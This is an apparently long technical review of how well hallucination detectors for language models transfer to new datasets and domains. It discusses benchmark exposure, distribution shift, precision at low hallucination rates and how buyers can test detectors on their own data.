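Some of the failures have other causes. AlignScore scored only 0.290 on sentences describing businesses, and Huang and Lane suggest that it had never trained on structured sources like the ones used there. Tuning a prompt can also fit a detector to particular data. Huang and Lane tuned GPT-5-mini's prompt on 45 examples, five from each test set. Its average over the six tasks barely changed, but its score on Mu-SHROOM fell from 0.642 to 0.520.

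### When detectors did transfer

The best evidence that text-reading detectors can transfer comes from an Amazon study, *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had six language models write hallucinated replies for three sets of conversations, then fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect the hallucinations. The three types of hallucination were a wrong name, an irrelevant reply and a nonsensical one.

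The detectors' average F1 was 0.938 when the same language model wrote both the training and test hallucinations. It fell to 0.846 when a different model wrote the test hallucinations, and to 0.867 when the test used a different set of conversations. Training on combined hallucinations from several models raised the score on a different model's hallucinations from 0.846 to 0.878.

Detectors transferred even better to an unfamiliar type of error in most cases. On the OpenDialKG conversations, removing irrelevant replies from the training data lowered F1 on irrelevant replies from 0.947 to 0.931, and removing nonsensical replies made no difference to F1 on those. But removing replies with wrong names lowered F1 on that type from 0.858 to 0.451. The drop was smaller on the other two sets of conversations (0.13 and 0.18). Irrelevant and nonsensical replies both break the flow of a conversation,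 so a detector can learn about one from the other. A reply with a wrong name can otherwise be sensible, and a detector doesn't learn to check names from the other two types.

The training and test sets were also very similar. All the data consists of conversations, and one procedure produced all the hallucinations, using the same three error types. Three quarters of the replies were hallucinated in every dataset, so these tests did not include the change in rate that hurt results for PsiloQA. At that rate, a program that flags every reply has an F1 of 0.857, if F1 is calculated for the hallucinated class, as is usual. The 0.846 for unfamiliar language models is below that, and the 0.867 for unfamiliar conversations is barely above it.

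The experiment shows that a detector doesn't have to depend on how one language model writes errors, especially if it trains on output from several. It gives much less evidence about whether a detector trained on these conversations would catch a wrong date in a contract.

Some probes also transferred well, again between similar datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe that Vankadaru and colleagues trained on MedQA scored 0.821 on MedMCQA, close to the 0.859 of the probe trained on MedMCQA itself.

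### Missing exposure or a harder test?

The calculation for BioMistral can be repeated wherever researchers also trained a detector on the target dataset. The first four rows below use probes trained on artificial PubMedQA and tested on MedMCQA. The last row uses Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression, trained on RAGTruth's question-answering part and tested on SQuAD.

| Model | Total drop in AUROC | Harder target | Missing exposure |
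|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.455 | 0.232 | 0.223 |
| Meditron | 0.424 | 0.327 | 0.097 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.268 | 0.178 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.389 | 0.115 | 0.274 |
| Llama 2 7B (RAGTruth to SQuAD) | 0.181 | 0.004 | 0.178 |

Missing exposure accounts for between about a quarter and nearly all of the drop, so no single share can be applied elsewhere. The medical results are more consistent when averaged over all twelve pairs of different datasets. Each dataset is the source as often as it is the target, so differences in difficulty cancel out, and the average loss from missing exposure is between 0.17 and 0.20 for each of the four models. A loss of that size would remove most of the advantage over guessing for a probe that starts at 0.80.

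For text-reading detectors, it is mostly unknown how much of the drop in score comes from harder data and how much from missing exposure. The RAGTruth-trained model's F1 was 0.51 lower on FaithBench's summaries than on RAGTruth's, but nobody trained a copy of it on FaithBench for comparison. Another detector's drop between the same two sets can give a rough estimate of the difference in difficulty, but the estimate depends on the detector. GPT-5-mini's score fell by 0.15, which would leave 0.36 for missing exposure. The score of FAVA, a detector fine-tuned on artificial errors in Wikipedia-based text and not on RAGTruth, fell by 0.45, which would leave only 0.06.

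A target dataset may also seem harder because its labels are worse. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 review the marked passages that GPT-5-mini had missed completely, and it attributed 64% of these misses to labelling errors. Training a detector on better data would not prevent those misses.

The best control is a second copy of the detector, trained on the target dataset's own training split with the same number of items and the same share of hallucinations as the first copy's training data. Researchers should choose both thresholds on the target's development split and report AUROC as well as F1, so that a poor threshold isn't mistaken for a lack of skill. The difference between the two copies' scores is then the loss from not training on the target dataset. To find out whether the second copy learned a useful skill or only the dataset's quirks, researchers would need to test both copies on new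 items about the same subject, collected in a different way.

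## Results on new, specialised and unusual text

A company that wants to check answers about contracts or clinical notes needs a detector that works on text unlike its training data. Researchers have tested detectors on financial filings, long retrieved documents, code and scientific peer reviews, and many of the scores are much lower than those on familiar datasets. A 2020 experiment on SQuAD shows that a low score on new text does not necessarily mean the old, high score was inflated.

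### New test sets for SQuAD models

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, tested whether question-answering models had overfitted to SQuAD's test set after years of competition. They followed SQuAD's procedure for collecting questions almost exactly, but drew on Wikipedia articles that SQuAD hadn't used, New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then ran more than 100 models from SQuAD's public leaderboard on the new questions.

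Their analysis splits the change in a model's error into three parts:

*L*(old test) − *L*(new test) = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling gap

*L* is the model's average error. The adaptivity gap is the effect of tuning models to the old test items. The distribution gap is the effect of moving to a different kind of text, and the sampling gap is the effect of chance in which new items the researchers drew. The new Wikipedia set should have almost no distribution gap, so a large drop in scores on it would point to overfitting.

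The table shows F1 on a 100-point scale for people and three of the models.

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

BERT-Large lost 11.9 points between SQuAD and the Amazon reviews, but only 1.9 points between SQuAD and new Wikipedia questions. People lost 2.7 points on the same Wikipedia questions, so the new set was probably a little harder. The model lost the other 10 points only when the text changed, so they aren't evidence that its SQuAD score was inflated. That score accurately measured skill at SQuAD-style questions about Wikipedia but poorly predicted performance on product reviews.

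People scored nearly the same on the Amazon reviews as on the new Wikipedia set. The models' scores fell from their SQuAD level by an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets had different types of answer or needed different reasoning, but these differences explained little of the drop.

SQuAD scores were still useful for comparing models. Those that did better on SQuAD usually did better on Amazon reviews too, and each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.4 more on the reviews.

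Three of the models in the experiment were known to have trained on SQuAD's development set, and their scores on it were inconsistent with their scores on the hidden test set. So this kind of comparison can reveal contamination.

However, the reassuring result on Wikipedia doesn't rule out prior exposure in today's detectors. SQuAD's test set was not public, so the 2020 models couldn't have trained on it, but anyone can download SNLI's test split with its labels. Besides changing the source text, the later studies of detectors use longer documents, different kinds of mistake and different hallucination rates, which makes them more realistic but harder to interpret. None of the studies below includes a newly collected version of the old test, so they can't separate overfitting from distribution shift as cleanly.

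### Finance and medicine

Sardana's *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*, from March 2025, compared detectors on DROP and five other datasets, which cover company finances (FinQA and FinanceBench), medicine (PubMedQA and CovidQA) and simplified explanations (ELI5). The detectors included HHEM, Lynx, a simple prompted judge, the judge model Prometheus, and Cleanlab's Trustworthy Language Model. Sardana concludes that some of them consistently catch wrong answers across these applications. The study shows the scores in graphs, without exact values. Because Cleanlab's own method did so well, an independent replication would be useful.

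These datasets are specialised, but they aren't all new. Four are the parts of HaluBench that contain GPT-4o's alterations. According to Cleanlab's version of the study, Sardana dropped the rest of HaluBench after finding widespread labelling errors. The dropped parts include HaluEval and RAGTruth, the two on which Lynx had gained little over its base model, so the finding supports the suspicion that bad labels had limited its scores there. Only FinQA and ELI5 come from outside HaluBench, and Lynx has results only on those two because of its training data.

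Detectors sometimes work in an unfamiliar domain. *K-FinHallu* (2026) tested language models on conversations about Korean financial documents, with hallucinations deliberately inserted. The strongest general models were competent at deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination. They had more trouble with small changes to Korean financial terms and with judging whether the documents contained an answer to the question. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task matched or beat them, although training on the benchmark's own style of hallucination may have helped it.

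Chundru and Biswas (2026) report a much worse result in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.915 on HaluEval but 0.52 on SciFact, a set of biomedical claims. They conclude that general training transfers poorly, which is plausible, but we can't tell from the two scores how much of the drop comes from harder claims, a different hallucination rate or HaluEval's unusually easy hallucinations.

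### New mistakes about familiar passages

Detectors can fail even when the source passages are familiar. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 750 summaries that ten language models wrote of 75 passages. The passages came from existing inference, fact-checking and summarisation datasets, so many detectors or their base models may have seen them. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the unsupported parts of the summaries.

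Balanced accuracy ranged from 48.7% for HHEM-1.0, slightly worse than guessing, to 62.3% for Ragas running on GPT-4o. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 52.0%, and GPT-4o with a simple prompt scored 56.2%.

These scores are low partly because of how the team chose the summaries. They ran five popular detectors, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, and kept passages whose summaries the detectors disagreed on most. When two detectors give opposite verdicts on an item, exactly one is right, so their average accuracy on such items is 50% no matter how good they are. Ragas may have benefited from not being one of the five, but AlignScore and MiniCheck weren't among them either and scored only 50% to 55%.

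Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to hard samples. Buyers therefore can't use FaithBench to estimate how often a detector will be wrong on ordinary summaries, and its low scores aren't evidence that earlier scores were inflated. The benchmark does show that these detectors still make many errors. Several of the researchers work for Vectara, which makes HHEM, but the results are not favourable to HHEM.

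Unlike many other tests, FaithBench also labels harmless additions as acceptable, such as a true background fact that the passage doesn't mention. A detector that flags these additions would lose points on FaithBench but gain them on a benchmark that requires support for every claim.

A detector can also do badly even on text in its usual format. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of detection method across four datasets. For two of the datasets, 37 language models wrote the responses to be checked. The comparison with human labels uses the other two, BEGIN and HaluEval, which came with responses already written.

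Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored 0.74 to 0.83 on the three parts of BEGIN, which consist of dialogue, but only 0.49 on HaluEval's dialogues and 0.53 on its question answering. These are F1 scores averaged over the two labels, weighted by how common each label is, and guessing would score 0.50 to 0.56. Because Critic did no better than guessing on HaluEval's dialogues too, the change from dialogue to question answering can't be the main reason for its lower scores on HaluEval.

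GPT-4's scores give a rough idea of how much harder HaluEval was than BEGIN. GPT-4's average fell by 0.07, from 0.77 on BEGIN to 0.70 on HaluEval, while Critic's fell by 0.27, from 0.78 to 0.51. If the added difficulty affected both equally, about 0.20 of Critic's drop would come from its training. That would be consistent with Critic having learned the mistakes typical of one source, but it wouldn't show that Critic had memorised any test items.

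In the same study, two of the simpler methods got misleadingly good results on two parts of BEGIN. They flagged every response, but because hallucinations are very common in those parts, they still agreed with the better detectors on most responses.

### Long documents

Most familiar test sets have short sources, but a retrieval system may return many pages. Chen and colleagues built TRIVIA+ to test detectors on longer text. The set contains 3,224 responses from three language models, and 35% of them include hallucinations that the models produced without being asked to. Its sources average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 in RAGTruth's question-answering part. The longest source in TRIVIA+ is 94,000 characters.

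The table gives F1 by source length. The fine-tuned detector is a version of Mistral 7B, and the other two run on Claude Sonnet 3.5.

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| Prompted judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |

If hallucinations were equally common at every source length, a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.52 (2 × 0.35/(1 + 0.35)). Two of the three detectors did no better on the longest sources.

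Lack of exposure doesn't explain these results well, because the passages come from familiar datasets, including TriviaQA, CovidQA and DROP. The fine-tuned detector had also trained on labelled items from TRIVIA+ itself, yet its overall F1 was only 0.663, slightly below the prompted judge's 0.694.

Length might not be the only cause of the drop, because the longest sources may come mostly from datasets with harder questions. PHANTOM, a benchmark of US financial filings, avoids this problem. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) explains that PHANTOM's creators took a question, an answer and a passage of about 500 tokens, then surrounded the passage with more text from real filings until the source was 2,000 to 30,000 tokens long. Detection got worse as the source grew. The question and answer stayed the same, so a detector's earlier contact with them can't explain the change.

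### Code, mathematics and tool use

OpenHalDet, the June 2026 benchmark from Li and colleagues, goes further beyond ordinary question answering by including maths problems, university-level theorems, code, calls to software tools, and reading questions in many languages. The table gives AUROCs for three of its 16 detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | Question answering | Maths | Theorems | Code | Tool use | Multilingual |
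|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model that wrote it, and this version of SelfCheckGPT measures how much several answers to the same question differ in meaning. Neither is trained on labelled hallucinations, so exposure to labels can't explain why perplexity scores 0.83 on tool use and 0.64 on code. The language model's training data could still affect these scores.

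SAPLMA was trained on part of every dataset, so its scores measure how well it can learn each format, not how well it would do on a new one. Even with that advantage, it did worse than SelfCheckGPT on theorems and multilingual questions.

Results also depend on which model wrote the answers. On the multilingual questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.79 with the smaller Llama 3.2 3B but only 0.60 with Qwen3 8B. A developer who tested perplexity only with Llama could easily overstate how well it detects hallucinations.

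These tests define "hallucination" broadly enough to include a program that doesn't work, even when there is no source text. GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels for code as well, although running the programs would be more reliable. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a detector such as HHEM can compare a contract with a summary of it.

### A detector for peer reviews

Most benchmarks don't reveal a problem that arises when hallucinations are rare. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies false claims in reviews of scientific papers, such as a complaint that a paper lacks an experiment it contains. The language model Qwen3-32B inserted hallucinations into human-written reviews from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. About half the reviews in the resulting test contain an inserted hallucination.

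General detectors did badly at identifying the altered reviews. On the NeurIPS reviews, HHEM-2.1-Open was right 51% of the time and GPT-5.2 58%, while a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned on altered reviews reached 90%. A version trained only on ICLR reviews still reached 86% on NeurIPS. Using another model to insert the errors lowered F1 by at most 0.02. But the instructions for inserting errors stayed the same throughout, so these tests couldn't rule out construction exposure.

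The team therefore also tried the ICLR-trained detector on 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews. Two experts had compared the reviews with the papers, without seeing any detector's output, and found genuine hallucinations in 20. The detector flagged all 20, but it also flagged 252 of the other 1,141 reviews, a false-alarm rate of 22.1%. Only 20 of its 272 flags were correct, a precision of about 7%.

Precision depends on how common hallucinations are. If π is the share of reviews with a hallucination, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then:

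precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table applies the same detector, with the same *r* and *f*, to the real reviews and to an invented balanced set.

| | With a hallucination | Without | False alarms | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 20 | 1,141 | 252 | 7% | 89% |
| Balanced set | 500 | 500 | 110 | 82% | 89% |

On the balanced set, four out of five flags would be right and the detector would look ready to use, but on the real reviews more than nine out of ten flags are wrong. Balanced accuracy is the same in both cases because it does not depend on how common hallucinations are.

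Nearly all of the fall in precision, from 87% on the altered NeurIPS reviews to 7% on the real ones, comes from hallucinations being rarer in the real reviews. It doesn't mean that the detector stopped working on real text. On the altered reviews, the detector caught 85% of the hallucinations, which, with its 87% precision, implies a false-alarm rate of about 13%. At the same rates on the real reviews, it would have caught 17 hallucinations and raised about 145 false alarms, for a precision of 10%. The remaining drop to 7% comes from a higher false-alarm rate on the real reviews.

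Training on altered reviews may have taught the detector to recognise the alterations. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 63% on the altered NeurIPS reviews, and training on ICLR reviews raised this by 23 points. On the real reviews, the same training raised balanced accuracy by only 6 points, from 83% to 89%. The comparison is rough because the real reviews left less room for improvement and contained only 20 hallucinations.

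Claude Opus 4.7, without any fine-tuning, caught 17 of the 20 hallucinations and raised three false alarms, while the fine-tuned detector caught all 20 but raised 252. The difference in false alarms is too large to be chance, though the difference in hallucinations caught could be, because there were so few. The fine-tuned detector may still be useful as a first filter, because it cuts the number of reviews that need checking from 1,161 to 272. Some of its false alarms may also have been real errors that the experts missed.

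Hallucination rates can be far from 50% in other settings as well as in peer reviews. In *HalluScan* (2026), small models gave hallucinated answers 93% of the time on one set of questions and 2.5% on another. A detector's precision in one setting is almost meaningless in another unless the developer also publishes its catch rate and false-alarm rate.

### What a developer can claim

Which claims a developer can make depends on what the detector had seen before the test.

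| What the developer tested on | What a good score supports |
|---|---|
| Items that were in the training data | Almost nothing about new text |
| New items from a dataset used in training | The detector works on that kind of item |
| An unfamiliar dataset in the same format | The skill carries over to similar text and similar mistakes |
| Natural mistakes in an unfamiliar domain | The detector works in that domain, at the lengths tested |

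An 88% score on SNLI's test split therefore supports a narrower claim for a detector trained on SNLI than for Bespoke-MiniCheck, which was trained on a different inference dataset. But Bespoke-MiniCheck's results on government reports show that its skill didn't extend to long summaries.

Claims about a new domain need the most detail. "Works on financial documents" could mean that the detector was tested on short questions with inserted errors or on 100-page filings with natural errors. A developer should state how long the sources were, who or what made the errors, how common they were, and whether the base model might have seen the documents. None of the trials above would justify claiming that a detector works on all kinds of text.

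### Testing a detector on the intended use

A buyer can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the detector on examples from their own system, such as contracts. They then don't need to work out whether an old SNLI score was inflated.

The examples should be a random sample of real responses with the sources the system retrieved. If the buyer picks only suspicious responses, hallucinations will look too common and the detector's precision too high. The buyer should use separate examples to choose a prompt and threshold, and should not change either afterwards.

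People who know the subject should label the responses without seeing the detector's verdicts. Ideally, at least two people should label each response, because the work is difficult. In Chen and colleagues' project, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time after training, and 89% of the time when two agreed. Bao and colleagues found that some of their specialists agreed no better than chance until they discussed their labels.

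Labelling the examples with a language model is cheaper but can be very misleading. When Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels in TRIVIA+ with a model's, the F1 of a prompted judge with three worked examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929. The judge scored higher without improving, because it made many of the same mistakes as the model that supplied the labels.

Suppose a law firm labels 200 responses and finds hallucinations in 20. The detector catches 17 of them and wrongly flags 18 of the 180 faithful responses. It is right on 179 of 200, or 89.5%. The standard error is

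√(0.895 × 0.105/200) = 0.0217

so the 95% confidence interval is 89.5 ± 4.2 points, or about 85% to 94%. That looks precise, but a program that never flagged anything would have scored 90%.

The firm should assess hallucinations and false alarms separately. The detector caught 85% of the hallucinations, but there were only 20 of them, so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 95% (using the Wilson method, which suits small samples). The false-alarm rate is 10%, with an interval of roughly 6% to 14%. The 200 examples are therefore enough to show that the detector won't overwhelm the firm with false alarms, but too few to tell whether it misses one hallucination in 20 or one in three.

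When hallucinations are much rarer, a simple random sample contains too few of them. At the rate in the peer reviews, 200 examples would include only three or four. One solution is to run the detector and then label random samples of both the flagged and unflagged responses. The flagged sample gives the detector's precision, and the unflagged sample gives an estimate of how many hallucinations it misses.

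Estimating how many hallucinations a detector missed requires checking a large sample of the text it didn't flag. The peer-review detector left 889 reviews unflagged. If someone had checked 100 of those and found no hallucinations, the true rate across all 889 could still have been as high as about 3%. That would be about 27 missed hallucinations, more than the 20 the detector caught.
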